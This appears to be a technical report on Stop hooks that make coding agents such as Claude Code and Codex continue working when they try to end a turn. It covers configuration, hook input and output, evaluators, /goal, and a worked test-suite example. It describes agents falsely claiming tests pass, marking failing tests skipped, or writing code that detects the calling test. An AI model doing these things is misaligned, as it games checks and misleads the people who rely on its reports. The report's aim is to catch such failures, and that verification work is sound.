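# Stop hooks: making a coding agent continue when it tries to end its turn

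## What happens when a coding agent ends its turn

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A person gives the agent a task, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours, then stops and reports back. A Stop hook is a check that runs when the agent tries to stop. If the check finds unfinished work, the agent receives a message about what is missing and continues. How much a Stop hook can achieve depends on why the agent stops.

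A language model only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and decides when to return control to the user. A tool call is model output that specifies an action for the harness to carry out, such as running a shell command or editing a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex. The harness sends the model the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model outputs either a tool call or a message to the user. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message with no tool call.

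Models retain nothing between requests, as Valente (2026) points out in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, so the harness sends the history again each time. The history grows with every step and has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at one time. Because models retain nothing, it is also true that a hook can influence the model only by getting more text into the next request.

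Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests the test command, and the harness returns output showing three failures. The model then requests the source file and the test file. After that, it requests an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. Finally, it writes that it has fixed the bug and the tests pass, without making a tool call, and the loop ends.

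Sources define "turn" differently. Anthropic counts four turns in that example, one for each reply from the model, and GitHub counts the same way for its command-line agent. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final reply, however many tool calls lie between. So does *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions that harness builders face, which calls a single request with its tool runs a "step". From here on, this report uses the wider sense because it is the useful one for Stop hooks. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and giving a final reply without a further tool call. Anyone who sets a limit on "turns" in a configuration file should first check which sense applies.

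### Who decides that the work is over

The harness ends the loop and hands control back when the model's reply contains no tool call. In the worked case the model's closing sentence was true, but the harness did not compare it with the test output. It would also have ended the loop if the model had skipped the second test run and reported success anyway. At every step the model chooses whether to request another tool or write the final answer, so work stops when the model judges that it has done enough.

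Bolin notes that the agent's final reply may be a follow-up question to the user. A question ends the turn the same way a report does, so a hook that checks only whether the tests pass will also make an agent continue when it has sensibly stopped to ask which of two designs the user wants.

Builders can try to influence the model's judgement with instructions. Valente built a small research agent called Ark, whose standing prompt tells the model not to finish before it has enough information from the project. Ark also enforces a check in code. In its 18-line main loop, the model ends a run by choosing an explicit action named "finish". A separate function first checks the proposed change, and if that function returns nothing, the loop continues. A Stop hook works on the same principle, with ordinary code deciding whether the run ends when the model tries to finish.

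A harness can run an end-of-turn check even when the agent ends its turn with plain text. Claude Code ends its loop when it gets a plain reply without tool calls, but it still runs a check before it returns control, because the harness can delay the end of the turn indefinitely. Joshi treats a plain-text ending and an explicit finishing action as alternatives, and says the drawback of the plain-text ending is that no end-of-turn check can run, which is too strong as a general rule.

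Turns can also end without the model deciding to stop. Joshi's list includes the user pressing Stop, a limit on steps, a spending cap and a failure that the harness can't recover from. A Stop hook does not cover all of these. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code skips its Stop hooks when the user interrupts. After an error from the model's servers, it fires a different event, whose hooks cannot make the agent continue. Keeping an agent working after a rate limit therefore requires another mechanism.

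### From an attempted ending to the next model call

A hook is a script or model query that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in the session. Claude Code has several dozen such points. One comes before each tool call, where a hook can forbid a dangerous command. A Stop hook runs when the agent tries to end its turn, and it can block the turn from ending. The block returns a reason to the agent, which is text describing what still needs to be done. The work that the harness then starts without a new user message is called a continuation.

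An invented example makes the sequence concrete. Suppose a small bookkeeping library has 40 tests, of which 37 pass and three fail:

- `test_rounding` fails because an invoice total comes out one cent too low. An agent can repair the arithmetic.
- `test_empty_file` fails because the import function crashes on a file with no lines. An agent can repair this too.
- `test_thousands_separator` fails because it expects `format_amount(1000)` to return "1,000.00". One of the 37 passing tests, `test_plain_amount`, expects "1000.00" from the very same call.

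A user asks the agent to make all 40 tests pass without editing them. The completion condition, which must hold before the agent may stop, is that `pytest` runs the whole suite and exits with code 0, which usually signals success. A Stop hook would enforce this condition as follows.

1. The agent runs the suite, sees three failures, and repairs the rounding. It reruns only `test_rounding`, which passes.
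2. The model writes a reply saying that the bug is gone and the tests pass. The reply contains no tool call, so the agent is now trying to end its turn.
3. The harness runs the Stop hook before it gives control back. The hook's script runs `pytest` itself: 38 tests pass, two fail, and the exit code is 1.
4. The script answers with a block and a reason, for example that `test_empty_file` and `test_thousands_separator` still fail.
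5. The harness adds the reason to the conversation and calls the model again. The new request holds everything from before, including the mistaken report, with the reason after it.
6. The model requests the source of the import function. A continuation has begun, and it runs through the same loop as any other work. When it, too, arrives at a reply without a tool call, the hook runs again.

Reduced to a sketch in Python's manner, the loop with a hook in it looks like this:

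```
while True:
    reply = ask_model(conversation)
    conversation.append(reply)

    if reply.tool_calls:
        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            conversation.append(run(call))
        continue

    verdict = stop_hook(conversation)
    if verdict.block:
        conversation.append(verdict.reason)
        continue

    return reply
```

The four lines that concern the verdict let the hook refuse the model's decision to stop; without them, this is the plain agent loop. The sketch doesn't limit how often the hook can refuse, so a hook that always blocks makes the loop run forever. Claude Code has a built-in limit on consecutive continuations to prevent this.

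The reason a hook gives for blocking matters because the hook's script receives the output of `pytest` and the model doesn't. Unless the model runs the suite again, it has only the information the script passes on. Anthropic therefore requires a reason with every block. Blocking also has a drawback for the user, who may see two closing reports for one turn because the agent writes one each time it tries to stop. Joshi includes this as a corner case, with an example in which the first report is false.

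### Where the technique came from

People were sending agents back to work before any harness had an official place to do it. In 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, described a technique that in its purest form is one line of shell script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line feeds a file of instructions to the agent, waits for the agent to exit, then repeats this indefinitely. Huntley named the method after the slow-witted boy in *The Simpsons*, and a Ralph loop now means any loop that gives an agent the same prompt again each time it finishes. Huntley used it to build a new programming language, CURSED. According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), an account by an early user, Huntley presented the idea at a meetup on 19 June 2025 and published the post in July. The loop runs outside the harness, so the agent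 does end its turn, and the shell then starts a new session that has the files on disk but no memory of the earlier conversation.

The hook began as a feature of the harness. Anthropic's *Release Notes* date the first preview of Claude Code to 24 February 2025 and its general release to 22 May. An unofficial changelog by Claude Fast lists remote sign-in under version 1.0.27 and the hooks system under version 1.0.38. Anthropic dates remote sign-in to 18 June 2025, so hooks arrived after that day.

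By Dex's account, Anthropic released a plugin in December 2025 that combined Huntley's shell loop with a Stop hook. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* describes how the hook intercepts the agent's exit and feeds the original prompt back in, so the loop runs inside the session instead of in the shell. Dex tried the plugin, disliked it and went back to the shell loop, partly because the point of the method had been to give each small piece of work a fresh context window.

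Built-in commands followed in the spring of 2026. On 30 April, the developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Codex 0.128.0 had added `/goal`, which he described as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. The user states a goal, and Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or has used a set budget of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. From the code, Willison thought the feature worked mainly by inserting prepared prompts at the end of a turn. Claude Code added a command of the same name in May, in version 2.1.139. Anthropic explains that after every turn, a separate call to a fast model, the evaluator, checks whether the user's condition holds, and the agent starts another turn if it does not. Anthropic calls the command a shortcut for a Stop hook that lasts for a single session. This hook uses a prompt to a model, whereas the bookkeeping example uses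 a script. The same questions therefore apply to `/goal` in Claude Code as to other Stop hooks, including what it checks and when it stops making the agent continue.

### Two ways to get the ending wrong

A harness with no Stop hook lets the agent stop whenever it ends its turn, while Huntley's one-line loop always runs it again. A Stop hook has to distinguish between endings, and it can wrongly let the agent stop or wrongly make it continue.

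An agent can stop with work undone. Huntley complains that Claude leans towards minimal and placeholder implementations, code that compiles but does little. He attributes this to training that rewarded the model for code that compiles, though that is a guess. Placeholder code can pass a weak check, such as a hook that tests only whether the project compiles.

A hook can also keep an agent working after the task is complete, or when the agent cannot complete it. Dex recalls Huntley describing what he called "overbaking", in which a Ralph loop that runs too long produces strange additions, such as support for post-quantum cryptography that nobody had requested. A month into CURSED, Huntley also noticed that his specification defined one keyword twice, for two opposing purposes, and that the loop had wasted a lot of time on it. More rounds could not have fixed this because the error was in the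 instructions. Both stories come from one enthusiast's project, so they show that these problems happen but not how common they are. A stricter stopping condition lets fewer unfinished jobs through, but it also keeps an agent working longer on a job it can't finish.

The bookkeeping library contains both errors. The first block was right, because the agent had claimed success with two tests failing, and the continuation repaired one of them, `test_empty_file`. Now 39 of 40 tests pass. Suppose the agent then reads the two tests of `format_amount`, sees that they contradict each other, says so and tries to stop. That is the best honest result available. If the agent changes the function to return "1,000.00", `test_thousands_separator` passes but `test_plain_amount` fails, so the count is still 39. Getting to 40 would take an edit to one of the tests, which the user has forbidden, or code that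 detects which test is calling it and returns what that test expects, which follows the instruction literally but defeats its purpose. The library is therefore an impossible task, meaning that no agent can meet its completion condition without breaking the task's rules. The hook cannot detect this. It runs `pytest` and blocks again, because the exit code is 1, as it was when the agent stopped too early.

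## Connecting a hook to the end of the turn

The simplest Stop hook is a program on the user's computer. When the agent tries to end its turn, Claude Code starts the program, passes it a description of the session, waits for it to finish, and reads the result from its exit code and printed output. For the bookkeeping library, a program that runs `pytest` is enough. Claude Code can also send the description to a web address, call a tool on a connected server, ask a model a question, or start a second agent to investigate. Users declare all of these in the same place, and they all run at the same moment.

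### Declaring the hook

A user declares the hook in a JSON settings file. For the bookkeeping library, the entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "Stop": [
      {
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3",
            "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check_tests.py"],
            "timeout": 120
          }
        ]
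      }
    ]
  }
}
```

`Stop` is the event, and the inner list holds the commands to run when it occurs. Because the entry has an `args` field, Claude Code starts `python3` directly instead of through a shell, so the project's path can contain spaces. The timeout is in seconds.

Many other events accept a matcher, a filter that can, for example, limit a hook to a single tool. Stop does not support matchers, and Claude Code silently ignores any matcher set on a Stop hook. Another filter, the `if` field, works only on tool events, and a Stop hook that contains it never runs.

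The file that contains a hook determines which users and projects it affects. `~/.claude/settings.json`, in the user's home folder, covers all of that user's projects on that machine, though sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read it. `.claude/settings.json` inside a project covers that project, and a team can commit it to the repository to share the hook. `.claude/settings.local.json` covers the project for one person. Administrators can set hooks for a whole organisation, and plugins can include their own. According to Anthropic, hooks from all these levels apply together, so a project's file can't remove a hook that an administrator has set. All the hooks for an event run in parallel.

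A hook that covers a whole project is often too broad, because Stop fires at the end of every response, even when the agent wasn't working on a task. Suppose three tests in the library are failing and a colleague opens a session just to ask what `format_amount` does. The agent answers and tries to end its turn. The committed hook runs the test suite, finds the failures and blocks the stop, so the agent starts fixing code the colleague never mentioned.

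One way to avoid this is to put the hook in a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of job. Claude Code registers a skill's hooks when the user or the agent invokes the skill, and keeps them for the rest of the session. If the hook is in a "repair the tests" skill, an ordinary question doesn't trigger it unless the user or the agent has already invoked the skill in that session. `/goal` also limits its check to one session.

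Hooks run with the user's full permissions, so a hook committed to a repository can also be a security risk. In an interactive session, Claude Code doesn't run any hooks from settings files until the user confirms that they trust the folder. With the `-p` flag, which scripts use to run Claude Code non-interactively, it skips this confirmation and treats the folder as trusted. A stranger's hook in a downloaded repository therefore runs the first time a script uses Claude Code there. Anthropic recommends reading the repository's `.claude` files first, or turning hooks off for that run with the `disableAllHooks` setting.

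### What the script receives

Claude Code writes a JSON object to the script's standard input. When the agent in the bookkeeping example first tries to stop, having repaired only the rounding, the object looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "session_id": "7f3c",
  "transcript_path": "/home/ana/.claude/projects/ledger/7f3c.jsonl",
  "cwd": "/home/ana/ledger",
  "permission_mode": "acceptEdits",
  "hook_event_name": "Stop",
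  "stop_hook_active": false,
  "last_assistant_message": "The rounding bug is gone and the tests pass.",
  "background_tasks": [],
  "session_crons": []
}
```

`last_assistant_message` contains the text of the reply the agent is trying to end its turn with. A script can use it to identify what the agent claims or to detect that the reply is a question to the user.

`transcript_path` points to the transcript, which records the session's messages, tool calls and results. A script can use it to check what the agent did, for example whether it ran the tests. However, Claude Code writes the file in the background, and the newest messages may still be missing when the hook runs. Anthropic recommends using `last_assistant_message` to get the final reply, because a script may find an older one in the transcript.

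`stop_hook_active` is `false` the first time and `true` once the agent is continuing because of a Stop hook, so a script can check whether it has already blocked. `background_tasks` lists work that is still running, such as a shell command or a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent starts for part of a job). `session_crons` lists wake-ups that the session has scheduled.

The working directory, `cwd`, changes when the agent changes directory, while the environment variable `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR` always contains the project root where the session started. If the agent moves into a worktree, a second working copy of the same repository, a script that uses `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR` tests the original copy, which the agent hasn't touched, and could let broken work pass. A script that uses `cwd` runs in the right copy but may be in a subfolder with no tests.

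### How the script answers

The exit code and the printed output together form the answer. The table shows the main combinations for a Stop hook in Claude Code.

| The script's answer | Effect | What the agent gets | What the user sees |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Exit code 0, no output | The turn ends | Nothing | Nothing from the hook |
| Exit code 2, text on standard error | The agent continues | The text | The text, as a hook error |
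| Exit code 0, JSON with `decision` set to `"block"` and a `reason` | The agent continues | The reason | The reason, as a hook error |
| Exit code 0, JSON with `additionalContext` | The agent continues | The text, marked as a system reminder | The text, as "Stop hook feedback" |
| Exit code 0, JSON with `continue` set to `false` and a `stopReason` | The turn ends, even if the same answer contains a block | The `stopReason`, if the conversation goes on later | The `stopReason` |
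| Any other exit code, no JSON | The turn ends | Nothing | Usually a short error notice |

Exit code 2 and the JSON block have the same effect on the agent. `additionalContext` also makes it continue, but differs in what the user sees. A block appears as an error even when the hook has worked as intended, so Anthropic suggests `additionalContext` for routine guidance, such as a reminder to run the tests. `additionalContext` has to be inside an object called `hookSpecificOutput`, along with the event's name. If it is at the top level of the JSON, Claude Code ignores it and reports no error.

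A script can also show the user a message without affecting the agent's next step. If it returns a `systemMessage` and no decision, the turn ends and the user sees the message. A hook that lets the turn end while the test suite is failing could use this to warn the user that one test still fails.

Claude Code writes a Stop hook's plain-text standard output only to its debug log. A script that prints "tests are failing" and exits with code 0 therefore lets the turn end.

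### A complete hook for the bookkeeping library

The following script runs the library's tests and blocks if they fail.

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
# .claude/hooks/check_tests.py
import json
import os
import subprocess
import sys

event = json.load(sys.stdin)
if event.get("permission_mode") == "plan":
    sys.exit(0)

result = subprocess.run(
    [sys.executable, "-m", "pytest", "-q", "--tb=no"],
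    cwd=os.environ.get("CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR", "."),
    capture_output=True,
    text=True,
)

if result.returncode != 0:
    output = (result.stdout + result.stderr)[-3000:]
    print(json.dumps({
        "decision": "block",
        "reason": f"pytest exited with code {result.returncode}.\n{output}",
    }))
```

The script first reads the input. If the agent is in plan mode, the script exits without a decision. In that mode the agent proposes changes and waits for approval before making them, so it is too early to check the tests. Otherwise, the script runs the test suite in the project's root folder. If `pytest` exits with code 0, the script prints nothing and the turn ends.

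When the agent first tries to stop, 38 tests pass and two fail. The script prints one JSON object whose `reason` contains this text, slightly shortened:

```
pytest exited with code 1.
FAILED tests/test_format.py::test_thousands_separator
FAILED tests/test_import.py::test_empty_file
2 failed, 38 passed in 0.41s
```

The script still exits with code 0 because it ran successfully. The agent then repairs the import function and tries to stop again. This time `stop_hook_active` is `true`, 39 tests pass, and the reason lists only `test_thousands_separator`. The script doesn't use `stop_hook_active`, so it blocks for as long as the suite fails. The task is impossible, so the hook needs a limit before anyone relies on it.

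Using `pytest` itself as the hook's command would let the agent stop with failing tests. `pytest` exits with code 1 when a test fails, and Claude Code treats 1 as a fault in the hook rather than a refusal to let the turn end, so it shows an error notice and ends the turn. This mistake is easy to make because exit code 1 is the usual Unix signal for failure, and Anthropic's documentation warns about it.

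The script captures the output of `pytest` because standard output may contain only the JSON object. If pytest's progress dots came first, the output would no longer start with a brace, so Claude Code would treat all of it as plain text and end the turn without an error. The same can happen when a shell's startup file prints a greeting. Anthropic describes how to find the cause in the debug log, which contains the line "Hook output does not start with {" in these cases.

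JSON is also safer than exit code 2 for this job, for a less obvious reason. Claude Code doesn't block if a Stop hook exits with code 2, prints nothing to standard output, and writes a message such as "No such file or directory" to standard error. This rule keeps a mistyped path in the settings file from making the agent continue over and over, because Python itself exits with code 2 and a message like that when it can't find the script it should run. But the bookkeeping library reads files, and a failing import test could easily produce the same words. A hook that copied the test output to standard error and exited with code 2 would then probably let the agent stop despite the failed test.

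A user can try the script without an agent by giving it an input by hand from the project folder:

```
echo '{"permission_mode": "default"}' | python3 .claude/hooks/check_tests.py
```

The command should print the JSON object if tests fail and nothing if they pass. Running it can also reveal a common environment problem. If the `python3` that runs the hook doesn't have `pytest` installed, the exit code is 1, just as it is when tests fail, so the script blocks for a reason unrelated to the agent's work. The script includes standard error in the reason so that the agent at least sees "No module named pytest". Inside Claude Code, the `/hooks` command lists the configured hooks and the file each one comes from.

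### When the hook does not run or cannot block

Stop hooks don't run when the user interrupts the agent or when the model's servers return an error. After a server error, Claude Code fires the StopFailure event, which is meant for logging and alerts. Its hooks receive the type of error, such as `rate_limit`, `overloaded` or `billing_error`. Unlike Stop hooks, they accept a matcher, so a team can send alerts for only one type. Reaching the model's output limit also counts as an error (`max_output_tokens`), so a reply that is cut off there ends the turn without the usual check. In StopFailure, `last_assistant_message` contains the text of the error, so a script that handles both events could treat "API Error: Rate limit reached" as the agent's own report.

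A Stop hook that fails also lets the agent stop. If the script crashes before it prints a decision, the turn ends. If it exceeds its timeout, Claude Code cancels it and discards its output. The default timeout for commands is 600 seconds, so a hook that runs an 11-minute test suite can't keep the agent from stopping unless the user raises the limit. Running the hook in the background with the `async` setting doesn't help, because a background hook can't keep the agent from stopping either.

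For many other events, users can reverse this behaviour by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`, which makes a broken hook block the action. Anthropic excludes Stop from this setting because a block would send the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. This is reasonable for a tool that improves the quality of the work, but it makes a Stop hook a poor security barrier. If the agent stops without being blocked, the tests may have passed or may never have run, and in the second case the user may get only a short notice.

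### The same check at other points

Claude Code also has a SubagentStop event, which runs hooks when a subagent finishes. A hook can return the same decisions as for Stop, and if it blocks, the subagent receives the reason as its next instruction. The hook's input also includes the subagent's identifier, its type and the path to its own transcript. The matcher filters by subagent type, so a team could check the subagents that write code and skip those that only search it.

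From version 2.1.271, some subagents deliver their report through a tool called `SubagentHandback` before they stop. For these subagents, `last_assistant_message` contains only their closing words, if any, so a hook cannot use it to judge the report.

TeammateIdle runs when one of several Claude Code agents working as a team has finished its turn and is about to go idle. TaskCompleted runs when an agent marks an item on its task list as complete, and also when a teammate finishes its turn with items still in progress. If the hook blocks, the agent can't mark the item as complete. This can catch a false report earlier than a Stop hook would. For example, an agent with five items learns about a failing test at the first one, before it builds the other four on the mistake.

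The script above won't work unchanged for TeammateIdle and TaskCompleted. Anthropic documents blocking these events with exit code 2 and a message on standard error, not with the JSON `decision`. The user would therefore replace the printed object with a short message on standard error and `sys.exit(2)`. The rule about missing files applies to TaskCompleted too, so the message should name the failing tests and omit the rest of the output. Setting `continue` to `false` stops a teammate completely, but has no effect when the agent itself marked the task as completed.

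### Hooks that fire at the wrong moment

An agent can end its turn to wait for other work to finish. Suppose the main agent assigns the import function to a background subagent and ends its turn to wait for the result. The Stop hook runs immediately and tests a half-edited file. The tests fail, so the hook sends the main agent to repair code that the subagent is still changing.

`background_tasks` lets the script recognise this situation. A few lines after the check for plan mode are enough:

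```python
working = {"subagent", "workflow", "teammate"}
tasks = event.get("background_tasks", [])
if any(task["type"] in working for task in tasks):
    sys.exit(0)
```

Letting the turn end here does little harm, because the subagent wakes the main agent when it finishes, and the hook runs again when the main agent next tries to stop. The script uses `get` because the list is missing when Claude Code can't reach its task registry.

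The set leaves out the type `shell` because many developers keep a local web server or log viewer running during a session, and a hook that waited for every background task would never check anything. But a long test run in the background is also a `shell` task. For a project that runs tests this way, the hook has to read the command line in the `command` field and wait only for commands it recognises. There is a similar question about whether the hook should wait when `session_crons` shows that the agent has arranged to check on a build in ten minutes.

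SubagentStop also fires for the small agents that Claude Code runs for its own features, such as suggested prompts and `/btw`, a command for side questions. Without a matcher, a SubagentStop hook that runs the whole test suite would run it after a side question. In most sessions these internal agents have an empty type, so a matcher that names the intended types excludes them. But if the session itself runs as a named agent, the internal agents have that name as their type, and a matcher for that name matches them too.

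Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs the hooks in Claude Code's settings file as well as its own. *Duplicate notifications when using Claude hooks alongside Cursor* (2026), a user report on Cursor's forum, describes a Stop hook that ran twice after every message, with no Claude Code session open. The first run followed the 2,244-token answer from the user's chosen model. The second came about 30 seconds later, after an internal model had produced 56 tokens. A reply on behalf of Cursor's team confirmed that the hook fires whenever any agent session finishes, including those of internal subagents, and that the input Cursor gave the hook had no field to distinguish them.

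That report concerns version 3.0.16, from April 2026, and later versions may behave differently. The workaround in the thread is to have the script ignore models whose names begin with `composer-`. Both sides called this fragile. One reason is that users can also choose Composer as their main model, and the filter would switch the hook off for them. The user complained about repeated notifications, and the thread doesn't establish whether Cursor obeys a block from Claude Code's file. Even if Cursor ignores the block, the bookkeeping hook would run the test suite twice per message, so a team that commits the hook for its Claude Code users also affects its Cursor users.

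### The equivalent in Codex

Codex follows Claude Code's contract closely. According to OpenAI, Codex looks for hooks in a `hooks.json` file or a `[hooks]` table in `config.toml`, in the `.codex` folder of either the user's home directory or the project. It loads all matching hooks from these locations.

*[hooks] stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* (Eternal, 2026), a March 2026 change to Codex's source code, added the `stop_hook_active` field and let a hook block more than once in a row. *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the same blocking output two months later, for version 0.133, and lists SubagentStop as well as Stop.

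| | Claude Code | Codex |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Event name | `Stop`, and `SubagentStop` for subagents | `Stop`, and `SubagentStop` for subagents |
| Output that blocks | JSON with `decision` set to `"block"` and a `reason`, or exit code 2 with text on standard error | The same two forms |
| Delivery of the message | The reason goes to the agent as an explanation of why it should continue | The reason goes into the conversation as a developer message |

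OpenAI's models treat a developer message as coming from the application's builder and give it more weight than the user's messages. A carelessly worded hook reason could therefore compete with the user's instructions. If the user has forbidden changes to the tests and the hook's reason is only "make all tests pass", the agent receives the hook's instruction with a higher rank than the user's.

The reason also stays in the conversation. In one of Eternal's tests, a simulated model writes three drafts, and a hook blocks the first two with different reasons. The third request to the model contains both reasons. In another test, the old reason is still in the session after the user closes and resumes the session. In the bookkeeping example, the agent would keep receiving the message that `test_empty_file` fails long after it had repaired the function. The hook's reason should therefore make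 clear that it describes a particular test run.

If several hooks block at once, Codex joins their reasons into one message. An answer with `continue` set to `false` overrides all the blocks. Codex rejects a block with an empty reason, reports an error and lets the turn end. In Eternal's sample session, Codex shows on screen that it is running the hook, marks the result as "blocked" and displays the reason as feedback before the agent's next reply.

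The bookkeeping script should work in Codex without changes, because it prints the JSON form that both tools accept. Codex probably doesn't set `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR`, in which case the script runs the tests in the current directory. The check for background work has no effect unless Codex supplies a list with the same name and task types.

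## Writing the check and the message that sends the agent back

The bookkeeping library's script uses only the exit code of `pytest` to decide whether the agent can stop. A command can't check some conditions, such as whether a guide clearly explains every changed function. These can be judged by a model, which may be an evaluator that only reads the conversation, a second agent that inspects the project, or the working agent itself. Every kind of check can block an agent that has finished or let one stop too early, as these cases from the 40-test example show.

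| Check | What it can see | Cost per attempted ending | Wrongly blocks when | Wrongly passes when |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Command with an exit code | The files on disk, as far as the command tests them | One run of the suite, no model tokens | The agent has stopped to ask which amount format the user wants | The agent has marked the remaining failing tests as skipped, so `pytest` exits with code 0 |
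| Evaluator that reads the transcript | The conversation, including the output of the agent's commands | One call to a small model | The agent sent the test output to a file, so the result never appeared in the conversation | The agent ran only `test_rounding` and reported that the tests pass, and the evaluator believed it |
| Agent that inspects files and runs tests | The files, and any test results it produces | Up to 50 rounds of model calls | It objects to something the user never requested, such as a missing comment in `format_amount` | It reads the import function, finds it plausible and doesn't run the suite |
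| Audit by the working agent | The conversation, and anything it looks up | More work by the main model | It keeps adding cases for empty files after `test_empty_file` passes | It again takes one passing test as proof for the whole suite |

### What a command can measure

A command tests the project itself, so nothing in the agent's report can change the result. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) ranks checks in five levels. Exit codes and exact expected outputs are at the top, followed in order by rules such as those of a linter (a program that scans code for likely mistakes), slower evidence such as a deployment, a model acting as judge, and a person's approval. Macedo also classified fifty loops from a public library by the check they mainly rely on. Half used the top level, a fifth used rules, and 22% used a model as judge. Macedo didn't run the loops, so these figures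 don't show that the ones with exit codes finish more work.

A command checks only what its author thought of. If the agent puts a skip marker on the two tests that still fail, `pytest` reports "38 passed, 2 skipped" and exits with code 0. The hook's author can catch this by adding `git diff --quiet a41c9e0 -- tests`, which exits with code 1 if any tracked test file differs from `a41c9e0`, the commit where the task began. The comparison uses a fixed commit because the agent may commit its own edits. The script can also require the text "40 passed", which catches a new configuration file that leaves tests out. Neither addition catches code in the library that detects which test is calling it, so someone or something has to read the code to find that.

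### How `/goal` evaluates a condition

In Claude Code, the quickest way to get an evaluator that reads the transcript is `/goal`. The user types the command and a condition of up to 4,000 characters:

```
/goal all 40 tests pass and no file in tests/ has changed
```

According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this sets up a prompt-based Stop hook that lasts for one session. The condition is also the first instruction, so the agent starts at once. Each time the agent finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model (Haiku by default on Anthropic's service), which returns a verdict and a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent continues with the reason as guidance. If it is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. The model can also end the loop by judging the condition impossible.

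The evaluator calls no tools, so the condition has to be something it can check from the agent's output. Suppose a full test run has three failures. The agent then repairs the rounding, reruns only `test_rounding`, which passes, and reports that the tests pass. The evaluator should answer that no full run has followed the edit, but it could accept the agent's claim instead. A full run that passed before the last edit also doesn't show that the code still works. A script avoids these problems by running the tests itself.

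The same limit applies to every clause of the condition. If a user writes "or stop after 20 turns", the evaluator also judges that clause from the conversation, using the progress the agent reports.

Several details affect how `/goal` behaves in practice:

- A session can have one goal at a time, and setting a new one replaces the old one.
- The command doesn't change the agent's permissions. In manual mode, Claude Code still asks the user before it runs `pytest`, unless the settings already allow that command.
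- If a subagent or background command is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code skips the evaluation. After 30 minutes of this it asks the agent to check whether the background work is stuck.
- Rate limits and overloaded servers leave the goal active. An exhausted credit balance, for example, clears it, and the user has to set it again.
- Typing `/goal` alone shows the time and tokens spent, the number of turns evaluated and the evaluator's latest reason. This is the easiest way to notice that the evaluator has misunderstood the condition.

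Anthropic says the evaluator's cost is typically negligible compared with the main model's. A user who wants a stronger evaluator can set `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_HAIKU_MODEL` to a stronger model, but that also changes the model Claude Code uses for other background jobs, such as summarising conversations.

A prompt hook in a settings file has its own `model` field, which avoids that side effect. The hook's author writes a question, and the model has to answer in JSON with `ok` set to true or false and a reason. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model receives this prompt and the hook's input. The input contains the agent's final message but only the path of the transcript, which the model can't open because it runs as a single call without tools. Unlike with `/goal`, then, the model may not have the whole conversation. A prompt hook therefore suits questions that can be answered from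 the final message, such as whether the agent is asking the user to choose between two designs.

### Sending a second agent to look

A hook of type `agent` starts a subagent with the author's prompt. The subagent can take up to 50 turns to read files and search the code before it answers. Its default time limit is 60 seconds, compared with 30 for a prompt hook. Anthropic recommends agent hooks when the check has to inspect files or run commands.

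For the bookkeeping library, the subagent could read the changes to `format_amount` and find problems that `pytest` misses, such as a branch that returns "1,000.00" only when `test_thousands_separator` is the caller. This check is slower and may give different answers for the same code. Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and advises command hooks for production use. A team could still use both, with the script checking whether the tests pass and the subagent answering one narrow question, such as whether the new code treats any test specially. A vague instruction like "verify that the work is good" leaves the subagent to invent its own standard, and it will usually find something to object to.

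### The completion audit in Codex

In Codex, the agent that did the work also judges whether it is complete. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of a goal serves as both the starting prompt and the criteria for this judgement. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that Codex can start another turn with a prepared prompt if the last turn has finished, no user message is waiting, and the goal is active and within its budget. That prompt requires the agent to check the objective against concrete evidence, such as changed files, commands it ran, test results or benchmark output, before marking the goal complete, rather than rely on a belief that the work is probably done.

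Forward Future's *codex completion contract loop*, a published prompt for Codex, gives this audit a definite form. The agent marks each requirement as proved, weak, missing or contradicted, and may complete the goal only when all of them are proved. At the agent's first attempt to stop in the bookkeeping library, an honest audit would look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence so far | Mark |
| :- | :- | :- |
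| `test_rounding` passes | It passed in a run after the repair | Proved |
| The 37 other passing tests still pass | They passed in a full run, but before the repair | Weak |
| `test_empty_file` passes | It failed in the full run, and the import function hasn't changed | Contradicted |
| `test_thousands_separator` passes | It failed in the full run, and `format_amount` hasn't changed | Contradicted |
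| The tests are unchanged | The agent hasn't compared them with the starting commit | Missing |

Writing the table forces the agent to connect each claim to a command, which in this case exposes the missing full run. The working agent can also run the suite when it finds a gap, which the evaluator in `/goal` cannot do. But OpenAI describes no separate model or script that confirms the result, and an agent that misread a test result while working may misread it again in the audit. Macedo warns against self-auditing and recommends using a different model as the judge whenever a loop has to rely on one.

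The audit also depends on the prompt staying in the conversation. When a session nears the limit of its context window, Codex summarises the earlier part to free space, which is called compaction. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how compaction in version 0.128.0 could remove the audit instructions. The agent might then accept passing tests as enough and close the goal early. One proposed fix was to insert the prompt again after each compaction, which would use roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens.

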